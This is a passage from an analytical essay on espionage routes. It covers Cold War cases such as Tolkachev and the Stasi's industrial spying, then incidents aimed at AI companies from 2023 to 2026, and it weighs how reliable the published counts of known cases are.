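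KGB surveillance of the case officers also slowed the operation. They met Tolkachev more than 20 times in the five years after 1979, on foot or in his parked car, but sometimes months passed between meetings. In the second half of 1982, officers had to abandon several meetings because the KGB was following them. One officer finally made it to a meeting by jumping from a moving car while a pop-up dummy took his place in the seat.

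### What the customers said it was worth

Every estimate of the material's value comes from people who collected it or used it. At a CIA seminar in May 1979, military representatives said Tolkachev had saved them up to five years of research and development. That December the Defense Department wrote that the US Air Force had completely changed direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its newest fighters. In September 1980 the department credited him with helping to shape billions of dollars of American research, which is not the same as saving billions. The Washington Times (2015), reviewing a book based on CIA cables, went further, crediting the material with letting President Reagan sign arms agreements safely, though many other sources must have informed those decisions.

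The Air Force's change of plan is the most convincing of these claims because it concerns a specific decision, though Royden does not say how much money it saved. A Pentagon task force was still using the material in about 1990, long after the initial excitement, which also supports the case for its value. The Americans had an easier task than the Chinese engineers who received stolen C-17 and F-35 files, because they only had to design aircraft and missiles that could defeat a Soviet radar, not build the radar itself.

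### The trainee who knew about the case

Soviet security measures slowed Tolkachev, but the leak that led to his execution came from the CIA. In early 1983 the agency told a trainee, Edward Lee Howard, about the case because he was due to work on it in Moscow. The KGB might follow any officer on any evening, so several officers had to know enough to take over a meeting. This made the meetings safer, but it also meant more people could betray Tolkachev.

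Howard then had trouble with a routine security check, and the CIA fired him that April. He drank heavily and made harassing calls to the Moscow office, whose chief saw them as a sign that he might give away secrets. The CIA met Tolkachev four more times after firing Howard. It had an escape plan for Tolkachev and his family, but he twice refused it because his wife and son did not want to leave the country.

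According to press accounts of a Soviet defector's statements, Howard contacted the KGB in Austria in September 1984 and met its officers again in April 1985. The Cipher Brief notes that he later escaped from the FBI with the same manoeuvre that case officers had used to reach Tolkachev. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, also gave it Tolkachev's name. Tolkachev had survived an investigation at his own institute through care and luck, but he could not control whom the CIA told about him.

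CIA (2008) dates Tolkachev's arrest to 9 June 1985. Four days later, a window in his flat was open at the agreed time, which was the signal that he could meet. If the arrest date is right, the KGB opened the window. More than a dozen men seized the case officer who came to the meeting, released him within three hours and expelled him the following week. The Soviet news agency announced Tolkachev's execution in September 1986.

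### East Germany's informants, industry by industry

The files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, cover a whole network of agents, so they are a better guide to what agents usually produce than one famous case. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used them in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how spying in the West affected East German industry. An earlier working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method in detail.

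The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch recorded the date, the source's code name and some keywords for each item it received. Its science and technology database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, supplied by 2,968 informants. Most informants were salaried employees, typically mid-ranking engineers like Tolkachev, and half of them supplied no more than four items. But the most productive source, with 5,344 items, worked at the East German embassy in Washington rather than inside a company.

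East German factories could request specific technology. In November 1986 the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples of a one-megabit memory chip and documents about it. Within two years informants had delivered a sample and the technology for making it.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industries. They compared each industry's total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, in East and West Germany. Then they tested whether industries that received more items over three years caught up faster in the next three. In simplified form:

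*change in the West–East productivity gap = ρ × (items received ÷ East German output) + effects of patents, the starting gap, the industry and the year*

The gap is measured in logarithms, and a negative ρ means that spying narrowed it. The working paper estimated ρ at −0.049. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of information, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points.

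Stasi evaluators graded about 40 per cent of the items they received and marked only 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable", but these few items accounted for most of the benefit. The large middle group had no measurable effect, though oddly, items with low grades also seemed to help a little. Spying worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the Western level. This fits the argument from the fighter programmes that using a stolen design takes experience.

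The published article concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a productivity gain from the spying of about 15 per cent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

Even so, the working paper found that West German productivity was nearly three times as high as East Germany's in 1989. East Germany fell further behind in computers and electronics, which received far more stolen information than any other industry, though the researchers estimate that it would have fallen much further without the spying. Industries that received more secrets applied for fewer patents afterwards, which suggests that theft partly replaced their own research.

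### How firm the estimate is

The Stasi did not distribute its spies at random. If the government sent them to help industries in which it was also investing heavily, the estimated effect of espionage could include growth that had other causes. The working paper allowed for patents, but these are a rough measure of research. It therefore included two further tests, one using only variation that came from informants already in place in 1970 and the other using what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. The researchers also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's secrets. If the link merely reflected events in West Germany, these countries should also have caught up faster in industries about which the Stasi received more information, but they did not.

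These checks make it likely that the spying helped, but how much it helped is much less certain. The published estimate is 13.3 per cent, while the 2017 working paper's figure, on the same basis, was about 6 per cent. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports 9.5 per cent from another draft, though as an increase in the gap. All three versions used the same Stasi records, so the estimate depends heavily on choices about method. With only 16 industries, a few could also strongly influence the result.

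The spies' own figures suggest an enormous return on the money. The Stasi put the yearly benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks by the late 1980s, while the last head of its foreign branch gave an annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German ones. That budget may leave out salaries. East Germany also had a planned economy under a Western trade embargo, with few legal ways to get the technology, so a country that can buy the same machines openly would probably gain less from stealing the designs.

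### A library with no outside connection

An air gap would have made no difference to Tolkachev, because paper in a guarded library is already cut off from every network. It would also have done little against the Stasi's informants, who passed on documents and even a memory chip. Howard and Ames betrayed Tolkachev, and the Stasi's database, which survived the fall of the regime, revealed the scale of its work. The victims' own security did not fully uncover either operation, and Glitz and Meyersson judge that West Germany caught very few of the informants.

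The pass rule was the most effective control on Tolkachev, even though it did not identify him. It kept him in the building while he had a document, with poor light and colleagues all around him. Its weakness was that it inconvenienced everyone else. Keeping the library open at lunchtime would have resolved the staff's complaint and might have kept the rule in force through his most productive months.

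The library also kept a card listing everything Tolkachev had borrowed, including many documents unrelated to his work. He thought the KGB would identify him from the card as soon as it suspected a leak. But nobody seems to have compared the card with his duties, and in March 1981 he swapped it for a clean one forged by the CIA. Such a record is useful only if someone reads it regularly and keeps a copy that the borrower cannot reach.

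Working with paper also slowed Tolkachev. He had to smuggle the originals past a guard and photograph them page by page, and in summer he could hide fewer under his lighter clothes. An employee who can plug a drive into a computer could copy the same 7,000 pages in minutes, so an institute with a digital archive has to control who can make copies as well as who can take documents out of the building.

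## Spying on AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in California, used a laptop and an internet connection to take more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI data centres, without having to photograph each page as Tolkachev did with secret papers.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding joined Google in 2019 and helped write the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential files about them. He began copying them on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He copied material from Google's source files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this evaded the software Google uses to detect confidential data leaving its network. He continued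 the uploads until 2 May 2023.

About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China that winter and attended meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own Chinese company, which planned to sell software for training large AI models. In one document, the company mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

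Google did not know about Ding's company. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But Ding was still on the staff more than 18 months after the first upload, so Google probably had not understood by then what he had taken. By comparison, the BRICKSTORM hackers, who had to hide inside other people's networks, went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

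The files described how to build and run a training cluster. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a network card that links them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. To use the plans for a Google chip, a start-up would still have had to find a manufacturer.

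Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A year later they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

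On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

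Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The prosecutors did have some evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state. He had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, and they said he meant to help two state-controlled organisations develop chips and an AI supercomputer. In the case of Zheng Xiaoqing, the GE engineer who hid files in a digital picture, an appeal court had accepted broadly similar evidence about local governments and state universities. Courts evidently disagree about how much such plans prove. As the case stands, Ding is an insider who stole for his own business, and his theft does not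 belong in a count of state operations.

An air gap would have stopped Ding's uploads, which all went over the internet. But he worked with this material every day and could still have photographed his screen, as one of Su Bin's partners did with the F-22 presentation.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a company in Shenzhen.

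The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October. He had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 and had lived legally in the United States since 2020. He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with taking model weights or code. He has pleaded not guilty.

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, which they used for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. According to the FBI's affidavit, Alfozan had asked an internal OpenAI assistant about six weeks earlier which meeting rooms held six or more people, and where outside partners usually met. Then, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an audio recorder that encrypted its memory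 card. Later requests concerned a second and a third recorder. The account shared technical identifiers with Alfozan's own. Prosecutors attribute the requests to him and have not charged his wife.

The room had no camera when the device was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the 28th. The room had a camera by 5 October, when it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room, found a second board of the same type alongside his wallet and identity card, and removed the board. Alfozan later sent the company a list of items he said were stolen from the bag, but the list did not include the board.

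Nobody has shown that the device recorded a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files on it. The company and the Justice Department have described the contents as encrypted, but the affidavit says only that they "may have been".

The affidavit suggests that having to collect the recorder, which stored sound on a card, was a weakness in the plan. The alleged visit on 5 October produced some of the strongest evidence against Alfozan. The chatbot requests also mentioned "live listening", which would have made the return trip unnecessary, but it is unclear whether the finished device could do this.

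### The Saudi connection and the defence

In arguing that Alfozan might flee, prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. This person was recruiting him to work on a forthcoming Saudi AI project and wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

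After the arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail company to help fund his release. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets to Saudi Arabia for his wife and infant son, CBS News reported.

These allegations could reflect either espionage or routine consular help and recruitment. A government that had lost an agent might well pay for a lawyer or a flight, but consulates also help citizens in ordinary trouble. Recruiting an engineer for a job in his home country is legal and common. It would become espionage if someone had asked him to bring OpenAI's secrets, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone did.

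In November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release his client and wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

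In October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must put up half the bond, and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

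He must wear an ankle monitor and stay at his home south of San Francisco. Court hearings are due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). By 3 December prosecutors had asked to return him to jail, again citing his Saudi ties. His lawyer answered that his client was obeying every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

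If the charge is true, Alfozan had a large advantage over the GRU officers who parked outside a headquarters in The Hague, because he worked in the building. An air gap would not have stopped the recorder, which was meant to capture speech. Staff found it within about two days, far sooner than Google acted against Ding, whose uploads were harder to notice than a physical device because they were a small part of a large company's ordinary traffic.

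### Attempts from outside

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no evidence has since linked the break-in to a state.

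The forum breach is still useful evidence of what an air gap would leave exposed. Engineers need to discuss their work, and a company that isolated its training cluster would probably keep its discussion forum on the ordinary office network. The public learned of the breach from journalists, more than a year after it happened, so companies may have kept other breaches secret.

In a 2026 phishing campaign, hackers posed as AI insiders to approach policy experts. In February they posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on Claude's military use. From July they posed as two former US officials, Lynne Parker and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, and invited experts to join an invented panel on AI policy or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to steal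 the recipients' passwords, according to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

The security company Proofpoint, which exposed the campaign, calls the group TA419. It linked the hackers to China through the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, all specialists in AI policy rather than engineers. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than steal technology.

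That conclusion fits the choice of targets. A policy expert's mailbox might also show who at an AI company talks to whom, as telephone records do, but there is no sign that the hackers used it for this. An air gap would not have helped, because the experts used ordinary e-mail accounts and strangers had to be able to reach them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from an AI model without breaking into anything, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill someone else's model without permission.

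Suppose a company opens several hundred accounts with an AI developer, under different names, and sends the developer's model a million questions on mathematics and programming. It saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If each answer is 4 kilobytes, they total 4 gigabytes, which would take about five minutes to copy at 100 megabits a second, compared with 22 hours for a terabyte of weights. In practice, the developer's own servers would send the answers out over days or weeks, mixed in with those to millions of genuine customers.

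In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about Chinese distillation of American models and called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The White House had already accused China of industrial-scale distillation. It promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which The Next Web considered an unusual arrangement between a government and private companies.

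Distillation is only partly espionage. The developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, so they are not secret in the way a chip design is, but the buyer hides its identity and purpose. The buyer also gets less than it would by stealing the model's weights. A model trained on the answers has different weights and can learn only what the answers reveal, and the buyer still needs computers to train it. It is hard to establish how much distillation has contributed to any Chinese model, because Chinese developers also do a great deal of their own research.

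Isolating a training cluster does not prevent distillation, which works by questioning a copy of the model that runs on connected computers. The developer can look for accounts that behave alike, limit how much each account can ask, or refuse to sell access to its best model. Refusing to sell access would work, but the developer would lose the revenue that pays for the training.

### Applicants under false names

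Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the filing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

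Companies list many risks in such documents that never come about, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. This statement carries more weight because it describes something that had already happened. However, it does not identify the applicants or the country behind them, if there was one, or establish that any were hired. North Korean IT workers use the same method at many kinds of company, so some of the applicants may have mainly wanted the salary.

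An applicant who did get hired would have a company laptop and a reason to ask colleagues questions. An air gap would keep a new recruit in sales away from the training cluster, but not someone hired to maintain the cluster.

The companies' recent precautions mostly concern people and buildings. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced models has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need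 approval to visit.

A locked area at OpenAI would physically keep people out, which the rule about who could book the executive room did not do. Staff monitoring is the measure most relevant to someone like Ding, but only if somebody compares what employees copy with what their work requires. Nobody seems to have done this at Tolkachev's institute. Separate buildings and closer supervision also hinder researchers who are used to sharing ideas freely, so these measures could become as unpopular as the institute's pass rule.

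### Has a state stolen the weights of a leading model?

There is no confirmation that a state stole an advanced model's weights in any of these incidents. The known losses are data-centre designs and the contents of an internal discussion. A court has found no proof that the designs were meant for a government.

Officials and former officials are more alarmed than this short list suggests. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They may have seen intelligence that the public has not, but their testimony is an opinion about the threat and does not document a theft of model weights.

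The chipmaker Nvidia has also been the subject of spying allegations. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, treated them as a test of how well the government helps companies protect themselves. They were still allegations at that point, so they cannot be counted as a known theft.

The lack of a confirmed case of a state stealing model weights is weak evidence that it has not happened, because many state attacks never become public and this kind of theft would be especially easy to hide. The owner's copy would still be in place and working, and the thieves could run theirs on their own computers without selling it or showing it to anyone. An aircraft built from a stolen design is harder to hide because it eventually has to fly where people can photograph it.

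## What counts of known cases show about the mix

Well-documented cases like Su Bin's and Tolkachev's show how each route works, but not how often services use it. Several American researchers and agencies have compiled longer lists of cases. A CSIS survey covers Chinese espionage against the United States by any method. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset covers hacking between pairs of states from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Jensen (2023) gave Congress the dataset's figures for China and Russia in *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage to Undermine the American*.

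*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), written for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, counts spies identified on American soil. The newest figures, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026), cover foreign attempts to get information from "cleared" contractors, companies the US government allows to handle classified work.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out | Share by method |
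|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 224 reported incidents, 2000 to February 2023 | Spying on other countries or on American firms in China, smuggling of controlled goods, more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits | Hacking 46% |
| Jensen | 114 Chinese and 113 Russian hacking campaigns, 2000 to 2020 | Everything except hacking | None, because every case is hacking |
| Nowrasteh | 1,485 identified spies, 1990 to 2019 | Hacking from abroad | None, because every case is a person on American soil |
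| DCSA | Collection attempts reported by cleared contractors | Other companies, and attempts that nobody noticed | Job applications 28%, approaches to experts 21%, business dealings 16% |

### Inside the headline figures

Only the CSIS survey compares hacking with other methods, and its figure of 46 per cent for hacking is less reliable than it looks. CSIS says the figure covers only cases where it could identify the actor and the intent. But it also says it found 104 hacking cases "in the last ten years", which is 46 per cent of all 224 cases on its list. The list includes more than 30 hacking cases from before 2013. If the 104 were all from 2013 or later, hacking's share of the list would be about 60 per cent. CSIS has probably mislabelled one of the figures. It admits that the list is incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

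Some operations also appear more than once. The Jiangsu bureau's pursuit of aircraft technology accounts for at least six of the 224 entries. Xu Yanjun and Ji Chaoqun each have one entry for the original case and another for the conviction. The indictment of the bureau's hackers and the later report on the C919 campaign add two more. Counting the bureau's work as one operation would change both the total and the share attributed to hacking.

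In the figures Jensen presented, espionage accounts for 90 of China's 114 campaigns and 69 of Russia's 113. Most of the others aimed to cause disruption. Only 32 of the 90 Chinese espionage campaigns targeted private organisations, most often in information technology, health care and energy. The dataset is therefore a better guide to how states use hacking than to how they steal industrial secrets.

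Nowrasteh's total of 1,485 spies needs the most careful reading. The government was the victim in 83.3 per cent of cases, and people who broke arms-export law committed more than 65.7 per cent of the offences against it. Arms-export cases therefore make up more than half of the total, and they include people who sold weapons to Mexican drug cartels. Companies were the victims in 16.3 per cent of cases, or about 240 spies in 30 years. Some of them did not work for a foreign state, because Nowrasteh's definition of commercial espionage includes stealing for oneself or for another American company.

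DCSA's figures cover attempts rather than thefts. Foreign services use job applications, and Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, but most people who send a contractor their résumé are presumably genuine applicants. DCSA did not say in its announcement how many applicants turned out to be working for a foreign service. It described "a significant shift toward human-focused tactics" and away from purely technical attacks, but gave no earlier figures for comparison.

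DCSA's way of collecting data is also biased towards that conclusion. A contractor's recruitment office sees every résumé it receives, but a hacker who gets through a firewall tries to avoid detection. DCSA is now urging contractors' staff to report suspicious contacts more often, which would raise the number of recorded approaches even if the amount of spying stayed the same.

### Why the lists disagree

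The main reason is that the lists count different things. One CSIS entry, for March 2021, covers Chinese hackers' theft of data from more than 30,000 organisations through Microsoft's e-mail software. Another covers Wei Sun, an engineer at the missile maker Raytheon who took sensitive technology to China on a laptop. Hacking makes up half of the cases in these two entries if each entry counts as one case, but more than 99.9 per cent if each victim does. Neither percentage measures how much technology China obtained, since the hackers may have found nothing useful at most of the 30,000 organisations.

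Datasets also differ in which incidents they include. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), a European database that draws on more than 200 sources, contains 2,889 incidents between January 2000 and May 2024. It covers more countries and more kinds of attacker than Jensen's figures, so its larger total is not evidence that Jensen missed thousands of Chinese campaigns. CSIS left out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, more than five times the number of cases it listed. Many of these presumably accuse former employees or business partners, so including them could have reduced hacking's share to a small fraction.

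Many trade-secret cases have no proved link to a state. CSIS says it focuses on Chinese intelligence officers and their agents, but 41 per cent of the incidents it could classify involved private Chinese citizens. Its list includes David Yen Lee, who downloaded secrets from the American paint company Valspar before starting a job in Shanghai with Nippon Paint. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Nippon Paint is Japanese and that the authorities arrested Lee before the secrets reached Shanghai.

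Removing cases with no link to the Chinese state would raise hacking's share of the incidents on the CSIS list, because the hackers usually have a state affiliation and the employees often do not. If half of the incidents that did not involve hacking had no such link, removing them would raise hacking's share from 46 to 63 per cent. The real proportion without a link is unknown, and the courts' different treatment of Linwei Ding and Zheng Xiaoqing shows how hard it can be to decide even a single case.

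The lists are not independent of each other either. The economists Kao and Tadepalli assembled 164 cases of attempted economic espionage against American companies, partly from the CSIS and Cato lists, so their findings will inevitably agree to some extent with those lists. They attribute 129 of the 164 cases to China. They left out cases in which only customer data was stolen, which CSIS includes and which are usually committed by hackers.

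None of these sources gives a share for close access or supply-chain interdiction. The CSIS list includes occasional examples, such as the spyware that Chinese officials put on the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trade mission in 2008. The list covers only Chinese spying on the United States, so it would not include the GRU's car in The Hague or the NSA's intercepted parcels.

### Are insiders the most damaging route?

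The number of known cases involving a method is a poor measure of the harm it causes. In its November 2025 report on Chinese economic espionage, ITIF wrote that insider threats "remain the most damaging vector".

The evidence for this claim is case histories and a few dollar figures. Companies had spent about $120 million developing the food-packaging coatings whose secrets Xiaorong You stole. DuPont had asked $75 million for a licence to the pigment process that Walter Liew later sold to a Chinese state-owned group. Neither figure measures a loss. The coatings companies still had their technology after the theft. The licence fee is closer to a lost sale, though China had already turned down DuPont's offer. ITIF gives no comparable figures for hacking, so its data cannot show which route does more damage.

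ITIF also argues that insiders who stay in their jobs are "uniquely damaging" because they keep supplying current information, while material from a single theft goes stale. It is comparing them with employees who take files to a new job, not with hackers, who can also keep their access and collect new material, as the Salt Typhoon group did for years. Insiders can last much longer, though. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and then Boeing, offered his services to China in about 1979, and in 2006 the FBI found more than 250,000 pages of company documents at his house. No hackers are known to have stayed in a network for nearly that long.

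It is also unclear whether "most damaging" refers to the harm from a typical theft or the total harm from all thefts. An engineer who can explain a design might do more harm than a typical hacker, even if hackers as a group do more because they reach so many companies. The amount of material taken does not show how much harm a theft did. The Stasi's records suggest that a few very valuable items produced most of the benefit to East Germany, so a memory stick with the right file could matter more than hundreds of gigabytes.

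Kao and Tadepalli offer much better evidence on damage. They compared targeted companies with others in the same industry, before and after the spying began. Where the theft succeeded, revenue was about 40 per cent lower within five years than it would otherwise have been, and spending on research eventually fell by a similar amount. The attempt failed in 38 of the 164 cases, and those companies showed no such decline. This makes it less likely that the decline arose simply because spies choose companies that are about to do badly.

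A fall of 40 per cent is surprisingly large. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that the comparison could mislead, because companies with poor security might lose more secrets and also do worse for reasons unrelated to the theft. The two groups did not differ significantly before the spying, but there were too few failed attempts to rule out a difference.

The study cannot confirm ITIF's claim, because its main estimates combine hacking with theft by employees. Kao and Tadepalli call employees the key route for espionage, but they do not base this on a comparison of losses. They recorded whether each case was a cyber incident, so they could in principle make that comparison, but the groups would be small because only about 80 listed companies in the data suffered a successful theft. Revenue losses were concentrated among victims that had claimed above-average damages, which suggests that the value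 of the stolen secret matters a great deal, whoever takes it.

ITIF has shown that insiders can do serious and lasting harm. Its claim that they do more harm than hackers is plausible for knowledge that a person has to explain, but the evidence does not establish it.

### Correcting for the cases nobody found

All these lists omit operations that remain secret. The known cases show the right mix only if investigators find the same proportion of hacks as of agents. If they are better at finding one than the other, a longer list of known cases will not correct the error.

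The size of the error depends on the chance of discovery:

*estimated true cases = known cases ÷ chance of discovery*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the public record contains 50 hacks and 50 agents, which looks like an even split. In the first scenario, investigators discover one hack in five but only one agent in 20. In the second, they discover one agent in five but only one hack in 20.

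| Scenario | Estimated hacks | Estimated agents | Hacking's true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find 1 in 5 hacks and 1 in 20 agents | 50 ÷ 0.20 = 250 | 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 | 20% |
| Investigators find 1 in 20 hacks and 1 in 5 agents | 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000 | 50 ÷ 0.20 = 250 | 80% |

The known cases are identical in both scenarios, so they give no hint as to which one is true.

Counts of known cases could overstate the share of either hacking or human spying. Hackers leave traces on computers, security companies make money by finding them, and one exposed server can lead investigators to many other victims. An employee who copies files as part of the job may leave nothing that looks unusual. But Nowrasteh suggests that many of China's spies are scientists and engineers with no training in espionage, who probably get caught through amateurish mistakes, while professional hackers often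 delete the logs that would expose them.

Discovery rates also change over time, which makes trends in known cases hard to interpret. The security company FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016, according to ITIF. Part of this fall came after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. CSIS also found that reported espionage dipped sharply after the agreement, but the dip reversed within a year. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that the hackers might simply have become stealthier. If the chance of discovery had fallen from one in five to one in 30, the same 300 true cases would have produced 60 known cases at first and ten later.

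The same doubt applies to the victims. In more than half of Kao and Tadepalli's cases, the target was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrow industry. Spies may well prefer the largest companies, but those companies can also afford more people to look for theft. Jensen cited a survey of finance chiefs suggesting that one in five American corporations had lost intellectual property to theft. If that is even roughly right, every list of public cases leaves out most victims.

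The counts show that hacking and human sources have both been in regular use for more than two decades, and that neither has replaced the other. The evidence for regular use of close access and interdiction comes from the GRU's repeated trips and the NSA's own documents rather than from these lists. No list supports a reliable percentage for any of the four routes, and the known cases are consistent with hacking being either a fifth or four-fifths of state espionage.

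## How services choose between hacking and agents

Known cases cannot show how often services choose each route, but they do show what a service gains and gives up with each. Most of these examples come from a single operation, so they illustrate the differences and are not averages.

| | Remote intrusion | Close access | Human source | Supply-chain interdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gives access | A network connection: Su Bin's partners reached Boeing from China | Being in range: the GRU parked beside the OPCW | Permission to be there: Tolkachev borrowed papers from a guarded library | The buyer's own staff: a Syrian company installed the altered device |
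| Volume | 65 gigabytes claimed for the C-17 | One official's laptop in Lausanne, which led to a whole network | About 7,000 photographs in Tolkachev's largest delivery | Call records from a national mobile network |
| Speed | Under two months from a target list to C-17 files in China | Three days from landing in Amsterdam to switching on | Almost two years from Tolkachev's first note to a meeting | Several months before the Syrian beacon made contact |
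| Reported cost | About $1 million for the C-17 group's team and infrastructure outside China | A $100 Wi-Fi device, among other equipment, and travel for four officers | More than $1 million credited to Tolkachev | No published figure |
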